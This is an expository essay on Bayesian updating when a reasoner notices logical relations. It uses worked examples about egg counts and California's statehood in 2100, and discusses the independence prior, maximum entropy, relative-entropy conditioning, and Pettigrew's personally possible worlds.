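# Bayesian updating on logical facts, and independence as a stand-in for unnoticed logical relations

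## Probability for a reasoner who has not noticed every logical relation

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly a person ought to believe things, and how those beliefs ought to change with new information. Its usual examples involve evidence about the world, such as an eclipse photograph or a run of coin tosses. But people also change their minds without observing anything new, when they notice that one thing they half believe implies another. Bayesian updating on logical facts is an attempt to handle these changes in the same way, by treating the implication as evidence. This requires the reasoner to have already had some degree of belief in the two claims taken together. One common proposal is to start as if the claims were unrelated.

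A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the rules for credences over a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. No possibility has a credence below 0, the credences on the list sum to 1, and the credence in any claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim is true. Credences that obey these rules are *coherent* relative to the list, so whether they are coherent depends on which possibilities it includes.

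Suppose a buyer is guessing how many eggs are in a crate. Let A be the claim that the number is a multiple of six, and B the claim that its digits add up to a multiple of three. The buyer thinks the farm probably packs by the half-dozen, and so gives A a credence of 0.6. The buyer has never thought about digit sums, and guesses 0.3 for B.

Each claim is either true or false, which makes four combinations. The credences in A and B do not determine the credences in the combinations. For example, the credence in "A and B" could be anything from 0 to 0.3. Assuming *independence* means multiplying the credences in A and B, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A *prior* is the set of credences a reasoner holds before learning the fact in question, and an *independence prior* sets the credence in every combination by multiplying in this way. The table compares the buyer's independence prior with a prior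 that has the same credences in A and B but treats the claims as related.

| Combination | Independence prior | The same, after learning B | Linked prior | The same, after learning B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| A and not B | 0.42 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| B and not A | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.28 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| *Total credence in A* | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

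The "after" columns come from *conditioning*, the standard rule for learning. Suppose the farmer mentions that the digits add up to a multiple of three, so the buyer learns that B is true. The buyer deletes the two combinations in which B is false and divides the other two by 0.3 so that they sum to 1. This keeps the ratio between them, which seems right because B is true in both and so gives no reason to favour either. The joint credences determine how evidence for one claim affects credence in the other. Learning B does not change the buyer's credence in A under the independence prior, but raises it from 0.6 to 0.83 under the linked prior.

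The buyer has not noticed, though, that A cannot be true unless B is. Every multiple of six is a multiple of three, and the digits of a multiple of three always add up to a multiple of three. The largest entry in the buyer's prior, 0.42, is therefore for an impossible combination, A true and B false.

### The material conditional and entailment

"If A, then B" can mean two different things here. The weaker reading is the *material conditional*, "not (A and not B)". It is false in only one row of the table, so the independence prior gives it 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.58. Rows in which A is false contribute 0.40 of that, and the conditional is true in those rows even if A and B are unconnected.

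Reading "if A, then B" as the material conditional, "not A or B", can have odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* repeats Hugh MacColl's 1908 observation that, for any two claims A and B, at least one of "not A or B" and "not B or A" must be true. On this reading, either John is red-haired if he is a physician, or he is a physician if he is red-haired. The conditional is also true whenever A is false, whatever B is. If the crate holds 100 eggs, for example, "if the number of eggs is a multiple of six, the farmer is a duke" is true because 100 is not a multiple of six.

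*Entailment* is a stronger relation. If A entails B, then B follows from A by logic, so A cannot be true while B is false. Philosophers have no single precise definition of the word, as *Entailment, Presupposition, and Implicature* points out, but its connection to necessity has lasted. C. I. Lewis built that connection into his strict conditional of 1912, which is true when the material conditional is necessarily true. The egg example also relies on arithmetic, and writers on this subject generally count theorems of arithmetic as logical facts.

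The material conditional is true in three of the table's four rows, so the buyer can assign it a credence and condition on it by deleting the row where it is false. Entailment concerns every possible crate, so it holds or fails for the table as a whole. To give it a separate credence, the buyer would have to add it as a third claim, which would turn the four combinations into eight. Entailment guarantees the material conditional but is not guaranteed by it, so someone who proves the entailment and then conditions only on the material conditional has used only part of what they learned.

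### Why the standard theory requires logical omniscience

The standard theory lists only logically possible combinations, so when a hypothesis entails a piece of evidence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows three possibilities instead of four. Making such a list requires *logical omniscience*, which means being certain of every logical truth and recognizing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, trace this requirement to two principles. The first is that every tautology gets credence 1, because it is true in every possibility on the list. The second is that if A entails B, B gets at least as much credence as A, because B is true wherever A is, and so the sum for B includes everything in the sum for A. The egg buyer, with credence 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, unknowingly violates the second principle.

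The best-known example is a bet on a remote digit of pi. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the case, and the philosopher Ian Hacking took it up in 1967. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit and reports the natural response, a credence of about 1/10 in each possible digit. That response is incoherent on the standard theory, because arithmetic fixes the digit, so the right one should have credence 1 and the other nine should have 0. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, use the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. To meet this standard, a bettor would have to work out the digit before betting, even if the computation cost more than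 the bet could pay.

Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the view that probability is personal opinion, did not think that uncertainty had to be about the outside world. In a 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* quotes, he allowed that we can also be uncertain about what a computation or deduction would reveal, if we are unwilling or unable to make the effort.

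The main reason to keep the requirement is that two well-regarded arguments for the laws of probability also imply it. The Dutch book argument, which de Finetti himself helped to create, treats a credence as a fair price for a bet. The egg buyer should therefore be willing to pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $70 for a ticket worth $100 if B is false. The tickets cost $130 together, but at most one can pay out, because A cannot be true when B is false. The buyer loses at least $30 whatever is in the crate.

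James Joyce's accuracy argument does not involve money. Each credence is scored by the square of its distance from the truth, with truth counted as 1 and falsehood as 0, so lower totals are better. A rival with credence 0.45 in each claim does better than the buyer in every possible case: 0.605 against 0.65 if both claims are true, 0.505 against 0.85 if only B is true, and 0.405 against 0.45 if neither is true.

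Both arguments consider only three combinations, and both fail once "A and not B" is put back on the list. In that row both tickets pay and the buyer is $70 up. The buyer's accuracy score there is 0.25, much better than the rival's 0.505, since lower is better. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, treats the choice of possibilities as the central question, because each argument shows that an option is worse in all the relevant ones. Hacking counted the possibilities that the person has not yet ruled out. A bookie who knows one logical fact that the buyer does not know can take the buyer's money, but so can a bookie who has peeked into the crate, and nobody calls the buyer irrational for losing to the second bookie.

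Ordinary judgments of rationality also suggest that a reasoner can be rational while unsure of a logical truth. Pettigrew describes a first-year logic student who has to work out whether Peirce's law, "((p → q) → p) → p", is a tautology, where the arrow is the material conditional. It is, but the student surely does nothing wrong by starting out unsure and growing more confident as each of the four rows of the truth table comes out true. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) describes Dr Watson facing a hard logic puzzle seconds before a bomb explodes, with the answer on a note beside him. He should obviously look at the note. Standard decision theory cannot yield this verdict, because it represents Watson as already certain of the answer, so even a tiny effort would be wasted.

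Some philosophers accept all this and keep omniscience as an ideal for perfect reasoners. Elga and Rayo show that the requirement cannot be relaxed for the rest of us by asking people with a single set of credences to respect only the obvious entailments. In a long proof where each line obviously entails the next, a person who respects every step never has less credence in a line than in the one before it. Their credence in the last line is therefore at least as high as in the first, even if the entailment from first to last is far from obvious.

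### Unnoticed relations, unapplied relations and undecided sentences

Discussions of the problem tend to run together three predicaments that call for different treatment.

In one case, the reasoner has never noticed the relation. The egg buyer and the logic student before seeing the truth table are both examples. A short proof would correct their error, and they would learn something new from it.

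A reasoner may also know the relation but not use it when forming the credences. Consider the claims that California will be a US state in 2100 and that the US will exist in 2100. Someone who has to put a number on each might well do so without comparing them. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2017), a critic of Bayesianism as a complete theory of reasoning, insists that such a case involves no new logical information, because everybody already knows that the first claim implies the second. People know so many facts of this sort that they have neither the time nor the memory to map all the hypotheses these facts connect. In Elga and Rayo's example, two people who both know how to spell "dreamt" see a crossword clue with four blanks followed by M and T, but only one of them fills in the word.

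In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz thinks that most of the hard cases are like this. He once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why the digit test for divisibility by three works. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by three. He says she could not have replied at any point that she hadn't known that. By this standard, even the egg buyer may have had all the needed pieces, so there is no sharp border between these cases and the unnoticed relation. Schwarz thinks the reasoner has the information but fails to access it, and he doubts that assigning credence to impossible situations helps. He asks what situation would make his move safe when he has overlooked a checkmate.

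His doubt is serious for any method that starts by giving some credence to "A and not B". The buyer's 0.42 is fairly easy to accept as a record of ignorance, but it is harder to say what possibility someone who knows what California is would be considering when they give credence to a US state existing without the US. Conditioning on a known relation also changes nothing if the relation already has credence 1. For the credences to change, we have to model the person as not having known the relation.

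In the remaining case, no available proof settles the sentence. There is a known procedure for finding the 10^100th digit of pi, but nobody can carry it out. For an open conjecture, such as whether P equals NP, nobody knows whether a proof exists. And some sentences of arithmetic have neither a proof nor a disproof from the usual axioms. The reasoner has overlooked nothing in these cases, but still needs a sensible probability to use, possibly permanently. A better computer would not remove the difficulty entirely, because no computable prior respects all of arithmetic (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*).

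An unnoticed relation is the most promising case for Bayesian updating, since the reasoner learns something at a definite moment. But the laws of probability don't determine what the new credences should be. Once the egg buyer sees that A entails B, the credence in "A and B" must equal the credence in A, which is 0.6, yet it cannot exceed the credence in B, which is 0.3. The buyer could restore coherence by lowering A to 0.3, raising B to 0.6, or moving both to the same value in between. Which of these is right depends on what the buyer believed about the two claims together, and the buyer had never considered them together. The open questions are what the joint credence should be before anyone notices A's bearing on B, and how it should change afterwards.

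## Assuming independence, then conditioning on each relation as it is noticed

The simplest proposal for someone like the egg buyer is to start from the independence prior and condition on each connection as they notice it. When the buyer notices that A entails B, they delete the row "A and not B" and rescale the other three. Their credence in A falls from 0.6 to 0.31, and their credence in B rises from 0.3 to 0.52. The new credences are coherent, and the buyer did not have to invent any numbers beyond the original two.

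A commenter proposed this method in the comments on nostalgebraist's post. In the post, nostalgebraist complains that the usual Bayesian framework assumes anyone who knows of two hypotheses also knows how each bears on the other. Real people turn rough feelings about each claim into numbers, and later find that the numbers break a rule of probability. They can change a number to fix this, which nostalgebraist calls plugging the leak, but they should expect more leaks, and this gives them a reason to doubt that the numbers ever described their beliefs.

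The commenter was not troubled by the leaks. In the commenter's view, people's actual beliefs are their betting odds at each moment, however messy, and plugging a leak is an ordinary Bayesian update. The commenter compared the starting point to a prior over sentences in sealed envelopes, where the reasoner has a credence in each sentence but does not yet know how the sentences are connected.

nostalgebraist was sceptical, partly because a method this simple would make the research on logical uncertainty superfluous, and nobody seemed to have set it out in detail. The update also appeared to need a credence in A given "if A, then B", which the reasoner would have to guess as roughly as everything else. The commenter replied that if "if A, then B" is the material conditional, the four combinations already settle these numbers.

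nostalgebraist then agreed that the procedure was possible, and blamed the oversight on a habit of thinking in the style of Andrey Kolmogorov, whose axioms are the textbook basis of probability. In Kolmogorov's picture, claims are sets of outcomes, and an impossible combination is just an empty set. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who regarded probability as an extension of logic, attached probabilities to sentences instead, which leaves room for doubt about the conditional.

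### California in 2100

In the commenter's example, A is "California is a US state in 2100" and B is "the US exists in 2100". A person who has not thought about the connection gives each claim a probability of 98% and treats them as independent. Then the person notices that California cannot be a US state if there is no US.

| Combination | Before noticing | After noticing |
|---|---|---|
| California is a US state and the US exists | 0.9604 | 0.9796 |
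| California is a US state and the US does not exist | 0.0196 | 0 |
| The US exists without California | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |
| Neither | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| *Total credence in A* | 0.98 | 0.9796 |
| *Total credence in B* | 0.98 | 0.9996 |

The person ends up with 97.96% for A and 99.96% for B. B should be more probable than A, because the US could still exist in 2100 without California.

The commenter also responded to the post's apparent demand that the new probabilities either match the old ones or fit between them. Here A ends up below 98% and B above it, and the commenter saw no reason to forbid that. nostalgebraist replied that the post was not really about updating, but about whether probabilities can represent what a person knows even at a single moment.

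### The formula for two claims

Let a be the credence in A and b the credence in B before anyone notices the implication. Independence gives "A and not B" a credence of a(1 − b). Deleting that row leaves 1 − a(1 − b), and the reasoner divides every other row by this amount. A is now true only in the row "A and B", which held ab. B is true in "A and B" and in "B and not A", which together still hold b. So:

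new credence in A = ab / (1 − a(1 − b))

new credence in B = b / (1 − a(1 − b))

In the California example, the divisor is 0.9804. Doubt about A rises only slightly, from 2% to 2.04%, but doubt about B falls about fiftyfold, from 2% to 0.04%.

The difference comes from the contents of the deleted row. Under independence, California is equally likely to be a US state whether or not the US has ceased to exist. So 98% of the person's doubt about the US was in the impossible row, and deleting the row removed it. The same row held only 2% of the person's credence in A, and rescaling restored nearly all of that loss.

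The pattern is easier to see in odds, the credence for a claim divided by the credence against it. The update multiplies the odds on A by b and divides the odds on B by 1 − a. Both claims start at 49 to 1, and the update lowers the odds on A to about 48 to 1 and raises the odds on B to 2,450 to 1.

These multipliers follow from Bayes' rule, as they would for any evidence, and depend on how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the US does not exist in 2100, the material conditional is true only if California is not a US state, which the person gave a credence of 0.02. If the US does exist, the conditional is certain to be true. Learning the conditional is therefore strong evidence for B, by a factor of 50. It is very weak evidence against A, because the conditional had a 98% chance of being true even if A was true.

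For any starting credences strictly between 0 and 1, A goes down and B goes up. Which moves more depends on where they start. If both start at 2%, the result mirrors the California case, with A falling to 0.04% and B rising to 2.04%. If both start at 50%, A falls to one third and B rises to two thirds.

The update also changes credences that were not in conflict. Someone who gives A 0.3 and B 0.6 already has more credence in B than in A, as the implication requires, but conditioning changes these credences to 0.20 and 0.68. So the method treats the implication as evidence about both claims, rather than only repairing violations of the probability laws. The joint credences determine how much each credence changes, so a defender has to explain why they should come from multiplication.

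### Maximum entropy as a reason to start from independence

One principled reason comes from *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a set of credences is. An improbable outcome is more surprising than a probable one. If a person gave an outcome credence p and it happens, the surprise is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, measured in bits. An outcome with credence 1 has no surprise, one with credence 1/2 has one bit, and one with credence 1/50 has about 5.6 bits. Entropy is the average surprise across outcomes, weighted by credence. Four rows with a credence of 1/4 each have an entropy of 2 bits, the most that four rows can have, while certainty about one row has an entropy of zero.

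The *principle of maximum entropy* is to choose, among all the distributions that fit what one knows, the one with the highest entropy. The idea is that any other choice would be more definite than the information warrants. The egg buyer's two priors, for example, had the same credences in the separate claims, but the independence prior has an entropy of 1.85 bits and the linked prior 1.78 bits. The linked prior's entropy is lower because it includes a connection between the claims, so learning about one reduces uncertainty about the other.

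Independence always wins this comparison. Hold a and b fixed, and let t be the credence in "A and B". The other rows must then be a − t for "A and not B", b − t for "B and not A", and 1 − a − b + t for "neither". That leaves t as the only number to choose. Differentiating the entropy with respect to t shows that it peaks where

t(1 − a − b + t) = (a − t)(b − t)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves t = ab, so entropy is highest under independence. This is the only peak because the entropy curve bends downwards everywhere.

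*Maximum Entropy for Hypothesis Formulation, Especially for Multidimensional Contingency Tables*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1963), treats the general case. A contingency table records how many members of a population have each combination of characteristics. If a statistician knows only some of the totals, maximum entropy leads to the hypothesis that the characteristics do not interact beyond what those totals show. If there are two yes-or-no characteristics and the statistician knows only the separate total for each, the hypothesis is that they are independent.

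Good interpreted maximum entropy only as a heuristic for producing null hypotheses, the default assumptions that statisticians set up to test, and he supplied significance tests to go with it. Another commenter under nostalgebraist's post similarly complained that Jaynes recommended maximum-entropy models as a principle of epistemology rather than as a useful tool.

The modest view fits part of the proposal, since the reasoner plans to give up independence as soon as they notice a connection. But a reasoner who conditions keeps three of the four rows in their old proportions, whereas a statistician who rejects a null hypothesis discards it. The fiftyfold drop in doubt about the US depends on those proportions, so anyone who intends to bet on 99.96% needs a stronger justification for independence than that it was convenient to test.

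### Conditioning as the smallest change

The other half of the defence concerns the update. *Relative entropy* measures how far a new set of credences has moved from an old one. It is calculated by multiplying each row's new credence by the logarithm of the ratio of new credence to old, then adding up the results. The total is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Raising the credence of a row that had almost none adds a lot to the total, because the ratio is large.

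Once the person notices the implication, the new credence in "A and not B" must be zero. Many distributions meet that requirement. To find the closest one to the prior, let Z be the old credence in the material conditional, which is 0.9804 in the California example. For any new credences over the three surviving rows, the relative entropy from the old prior splits into two parts:

- the relative entropy from the old credences in those three rows after dividing them by Z
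- the logarithm of 1/Z

The second part does not depend on the new credences. The first part is zero only if the new credences are the old ones divided by Z, which is what conditioning produces. So conditioning is the smallest change that makes the implication certain. The change is 0.029 bits for California and 0.79 bits for the egg buyer, who had put much more credence in the impossible row.

Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, derive the same result for experimental data. They start with a joint distribution over the data and an unknown quantity, require the data to have the observed value, and find the distribution with the smallest relative entropy from the starting one. This is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives. The update changes the credences about the data but not the credences about the unknown quantity given each possible value of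 the data. Giffin and Caticha see this as an instance of minimal updating, in which one revises only the beliefs that need correcting in light of the new evidence. The algebra also applies when the "data" is whether the material conditional is true, though their paper is not about logical facts.

Conditioning has the further advantage that someone who notices several relations ends with the same credences whatever order they were noticed in. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) calls constraints *commuting* if imposing them together gives the same result as imposing them one after another. Observed data commute in this sense, and so do deleted rows. Long chains of implications can still push credences to extremes.

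Both halves of the defence also follow from a single principle, because ordinary maximum entropy is the special case of relative entropy with a uniform starting distribution. If we start with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four rows, the smallest change that gives A and B 98% each leads to the independence prior. The smallest change from there that removes "A and not B" leads to the commenter's answer of 97.96% for A and 99.96% for B.

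### Whether the original credences should survive

The same principle can also give a different answer. In the calculation above, the person drops the requirement that A and B each have probability 0.98 once they notice the implication. Suppose they keep it and impose all the requirements together. "A and not B" must have probability 0, so "A and B" must have all of A's 0.98. This is also all of B's 0.98, so the US existing without California has probability 0, and "neither" has the remaining 0.02.

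The person is now certain that A and B are equivalent, and so is sure that California will be a US state in 2100 if the US still exists, merely because two rough guesses happened to match. The egg buyer, with 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, does not even have this option.

Giffin and Caticha discuss this choice using a factory that makes loaded dice. The dice are not identical, but on average across the factory's output, face 2 is twice as likely to come up as face 5. In one problem, a customer buys a single die and tosses it repeatedly. The customer should use the factory average to form a prior and then let the tosses override it, because they are about this particular die. In the other problem, a quality control engineer tosses randomly chosen dice to learn about the whole factory. The average is still true of the factory, so the engineer's conclusion has to be consistent with both the average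 and the tosses.

The two solutions look almost identical when written out but generally give different numbers. Giffin and Caticha treat them as answers to different problems, because the customer and the engineer have different information. Their rule is to impose constraints in sequence if the new one makes the old one obsolete, and together if the old one is still valid.

In the California example, the commenter was right to let the two 98% credences change after noticing the implication. Unlike the factory's averages, these credences were not measured. nostalgebraist describes such numbers as translations of feelings like "very likely" and "pretty likely", which come from heuristics of limited resolution. Keeping both at 98% would mean becoming certain that California will never leave the US, and it would be strange to accept that certainty just to preserve a rough translation.

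But the person could also keep one credence and revise the other. Each row of the next table gives the smallest change from the independence prior that makes the implication certain while holding fixed what the first column lists.

| Credences kept | New credence in A | New credence in B | The US exists without California | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.96% | 99.96% | 2.00% | 0.029 bits |
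| A only | 98% | 99.96% | 1.96% | 0.029 bits |
| B only | 96.04% | 98% | 1.96% | 0.113 bits |
| Both | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0.141 bits |

Keeping only B is often the most natural choice. Suppose the person based the 98% for B on how long large countries tend to last. Noticing that California needs a US to belong to is not evidence about how long countries last, so it is hard to see why doubt about the US should shrink fiftyfold. The person would more naturally conclude that they had overlooked the ways the US might end when they gave California 98%, and lower that figure to about 96%.

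By relative entropy, though, this change is about four times as large as the commenter's. The independence prior gave "neither" a probability of only 0.0004, and keeping 2% doubt about the US means raising that to 0.02. This fiftyfold increase makes the relative entropy large, even though the person never had an opinion about "neither" and got the 0.0004 by multiplying. The smallest change from the independence prior may therefore be quite different from the smallest change to what the person thought.

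Keeping A would make more sense for someone who had studied California's prospects carefully and only guessed at those of the US. The two 98% figures could have come from either kind of person. Choosing between the lines of the table requires knowing what the credences were based on, which the independence prior does not include.

The order of events matters too. Someone who gives both claims 98% credence before noticing the implication, and then conditions on it, ends up on the first line of the table, while someone who notices the implication first and then settles on 98% for both ends up on the last. A defender of the method can fairly object that nobody who had already seen the implication would choose 98% for both. But then the original figures were provisional guesses made without a relevant fact, and it is less clear why the person's joint distribution should have had to match them.

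The maximum entropy answer also depends on which claims the reasoner starts with. Suppose another person starts with B and C, where C is the claim that California will be a US state in 2100 if the US exists then. This person counts C as true or false even in cases where the US has ended. A is true exactly when B and C are both true. If this person gives B and C 98% each and treats them as independent, A gets 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%, and B stays at 98%. No row is impossible, so this person deletes none.

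That matches the row of the table where the person keeps only B. Both people made two 98% guesses and maximized entropy, yet one has 2% doubt that the US survives and the other has 0.04%. Maximum entropy selects a joint distribution once someone has chosen the claims, but it gives no way to choose them.

### More evidence as the remedy

The commenter admitted that the numbers might still look fake, since the probability of B changed so much more than that of A. The commenter's explanation was that the starting prior contained very little information, and that more data would lead the reasoner to the truth.

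The update moved the odds on B from 49 to 1 to 2,450 to 1, though the person learned nothing about American politics. To return to 98%, they would need evidence that is 50 times as likely if the US will not exist in 2100 as if it will. Evidence that strong may eventually arrive, but the person may have to act before then. Suppose someone asks them to sell a ticket that pays $100 if the US no longer exists in 2100. They would have considered $2 a fair price before noticing the implication, but would now consider 4 cents fair.

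The reply is more convincing when evidence is easy to get. The egg buyer can open the crate and count, and then the starting credences no longer matter. The method also has the advantage that conditioning removes only the impossible row. The person still has about 2% credence that the US exists without California, and news of a serious secession movement could raise it. Someone who had kept both credences at 98% would have zero credence in that outcome, and conditioning could never raise it.

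But if later evidence justifies the method, independence has no special status. The linked prior from the egg example would do just as well, as would any other prior that gives some credence to every real possibility. The choice of prior matters most while evidence is scarce, when the prospect of later correction doesn't help us choose. nostalgebraist was unsure that the correction would come if new implications kept arriving along with the evidence, and also objected that nobody really holds the independence prior.

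## Leaving the joint probabilities undefined

nostalgebraist's objection that nobody really holds the independence prior rests on what happens when someone inspects it. Suppose someone writes the prior down for the California example and goes through it, asking of each row whether they really believe it. When they get to "California is a US state and the US does not exist", they can only judge the entry by asking whether such a thing could happen, and then they notice that it couldn't. So they stop holding the prior as soon as they look at it. Before they look, nostalgebraist thinks, the rows are simply empty.

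The independence prior also gives the egg buyer a credence of exactly 0.58 in the material conditional, even though someone who has never wondered whether A implies B has no view on the question. For nostalgebraist, the prior is therefore no more agnostic about logic than the credences that replace it, and the credence it assigns to the conditional is wrong.

The argument from inspecting the rows works better for California than for the eggs. The egg buyer can study "the number is a multiple of six and its digits do not add up to a multiple of three", see nothing wrong with it, and offer a credence, perhaps even 0.42. So a person can inspect something like the independence prior and still hold it, if the implication is hard enough to see. But the buyer probably had no numerical credence in that statement before being asked for one.

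nostalgebraist also doubts that numbers translated from rough feelings can bear this much arithmetic. In nostalgebraist's example, one event feels very likely. Another feels pretty likely, and so does the combination of the two, although neither event implies the other. The feelings are harmless, because the scale is coarse. But suppose "very likely" becomes 0.9 and "pretty likely" becomes 0.7. The second event then has a credence of 0.7 and so does the combination, which leaves nothing for the second event happening without the first. The person would have to call that impossible, though they see no reason why it couldn't happen.

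nostalgebraist still finds probabilities useful for single decisions. Someone can work out that a plan is worth trying only if some event is at least 97% likely, and then ask whether the event feels that likely. This takes one translation and no table.

### Replies from the discussion

The commenter's view that people's real beliefs are their betting odds is reasonable for the separate claims. If the egg buyer would pay up to $60 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, then in a good sense their credence in A is 0.6, whatever they feel. The view helps less with combinations of claims, because finding the odds on "A and not B" requires somebody to offer the bet, and in the California example the offer reveals the implication.

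The buyer's separate probabilities for A and B still limit the undefined joint ones. If A has 0.6 and B has 0.3, "A and B" can have at most 0.3, so "A and not B" must have at least 0.3, even if the buyer has never thought about it. In the California example, however, two credences of 98% are compatible with giving the impossible row zero probability.

Another commenter defended the laws of probability as a diagnostic tool. People who can predict which way their own credence will move are violating those laws, and under certain conditions, some other way of making decisions would serve them better whatever happens. The commenter admitted that it is unclear what to do on discovering such a violation, but it is still a reason to look for the source of the inconsistency, as one would after finding a contradiction in one's beliefs.

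nostalgebraist can accept this use of probability. The dispute is over whether the laws of probability also tell people what to do when their information does not fit the required form. To make it fit, they would have to collect more information, which costs something, or ignore part of what they know. Theorems about problems that already have the right form do not recommend either course.

### Possibilities that a person has not ruled out

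Pettigrew, building on Hacking's 1967 paper, offers a more exact way to leave the joint probabilities undefined. He distinguishes the possibilities a person leaves open from the claims the person has credences in. The egg buyer leaves open all four combinations of A and B, but has credences only in A and in B separately.

A world is *personally possible* for someone if nothing they have seen, heard or worked out has ruled it out. People who know that only one team can win the Rugby World Cup can rule out the worlds in which England won in 2019 when they hear that South Africa did. Students who finish a truth table for a tautology can rule out the worlds in which it is false. Until then, those worlds remain personally possible for them, although they are logically impossible.

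The Dutch book and accuracy arguments depend on which worlds count as relevant, and Pettigrew reaches his view by first considering narrower sets of worlds. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational. Counting every world that is really possible is still too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so Carmichael could not have been a protégé of Ella Baker unless Ture was too. But someone who has never heard of the name change is not irrational to bet as if they were two people. The same is true of logical facts. Pettigrew concludes that a choice is irrational when the person could tell, from what they have ruled out so far, that another would be better.

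We can write each world as a row of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each true claim and a 0 for each false one. De Finetti proved that a bookie can guarantee a profit from someone's credences unless those credences are a weighted average of the rows, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that, for a large family of scoring rules, the same condition determines whether some other set of credences would be more accurate in every world.

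With all four worlds open, the egg buyer's rows for A and B are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their weighted averages include every possible pair of credences, so 0.6 and 0.3 are acceptable. Without the row (1, 0), B's entry is at least as high as A's in every row, and so in every average. The buyer's credences are then no longer acceptable, and the bookie's earlier bets again guarantee the buyer a loss.

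The requirement is only that some suitable weights exist. Nobody needs to hold them as joint credences, even though they look like joint credences. For the egg buyer, independence gives "A and B" a weight of 0.18, but other values would also work.

In Pettigrew's own example, a person has credences in three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but the person has not yet considered how the sentences are built, so all eight combinations of truth values count as worlds.

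| A | B | C | Still open after learning that C is "A or B" | Still open after also learning that A and B exclude each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | no |
| true | true | false | no | no |
| true | false | true | yes | yes |
| true | false | false | no | no |
| false | true | true | yes | yes |
| false | true | false | no | no |
| false | false | true | no | no |
| false | false | false | yes | yes |

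While all eight worlds are open, the person can assign any credences to A, B and C. They could give A 0.6, B 0.3 and C only 0.1, even if C means "A or B", which would make "A or B" less probable than A. Once they learn that C means "A or B", only four worlds remain. Their credence in C must then be at least as high as their credence in A and in B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If they keep their credences in A and B, their credence in C must be between 0.6 and 0.9. If they also learn that A and B cannot both be true, three worlds remain and their credence in C must be exactly 0.9.

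This example may not need impossible worlds. Schwarz points out that some apparent ignorance of necessary truths is ignorance about words. He might say that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit while walking about in a T-shirt, sure that it is above 10 degrees Celsius. These are the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Someone who has not realised that C is "A or B" may likewise be unsure what C means, and a world where C means something else is possible. The egg buyer is a harder case, because they understand both claims.

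### Updating without a joint credence

People sometimes learn a sentence they already had a credence in. For example, a student may be half sure of a formula and then hear from a tutor that it is a tautology. Pettigrew recommends ordinary conditioning in such cases. The commenter's method is also a case of this kind, because the independence prior includes a credence in the material conditional.

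But a person can also rule out worlds without learning any sentence they had considered. The person who discovers what C is had credences in A, B and C, but none in "C is true exactly when A or B is". Adding that sentence to the list would not help. It could be true or false in each of the eight worlds, so there would now be sixteen. To use the sentence, the person would first have to know how its truth depends on A, B and C. If they needed another sentence to express that, the same problem would arise. Pettigrew concludes that some learning has to remove worlds directly.

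Two well-known arguments for conditioning do not cover this kind of learning. They compare ways of updating by how well the person should expect each to work, and the person needs a credence in every world to calculate that expectation. Two others still apply, a Dutch book argument from David Lewis and an accuracy argument from Ray Briggs and Pettigrew, because they rule out a plan only if some alternative does better in every world. They lead to a rule that Pettigrew calls *superconditionalization*.

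The rule applies to plans for updating. Before learning anything, the person decides what their new credences would be after each thing they might find out. The plan is acceptable if at least one set of joint credences fits the person's present credences and produces all the planned ones by conditioning. The person does not have to hold those joint credences.

In Pettigrew's illustration, someone who knows that C is "A or B" gives A 1/4, B 2/3 and C 3/4, and is about to learn whether A and B are both true. If they are, all three credences will become 1. If not, the person plans to have 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C. The plan is acceptable because of these weights:

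| World | Weight | Weight after learning that A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/12 | 0 |
| A and not B | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| B and not A | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Here only one set of weights fits, since a credence in "A or B" determines the credence in "A and B". The egg buyer has no credence in "A or B", so more than one set fits. If the buyer learns the material conditional and deletes "A and not B", the result depends on which joint credence we assume the buyer had before.

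| Credence in "A and B" beforehand | New credence in A | New credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.18 (independence) | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Each of these could be part of an acceptable plan. In all of them A falls and B rises, so even without a joint credence the buyer knows the direction of the change, but not its size. In the California example, the same calculation leaves the doubt about the US anywhere between 0 and 2%, so the fiftyfold drop came entirely from assuming independence.

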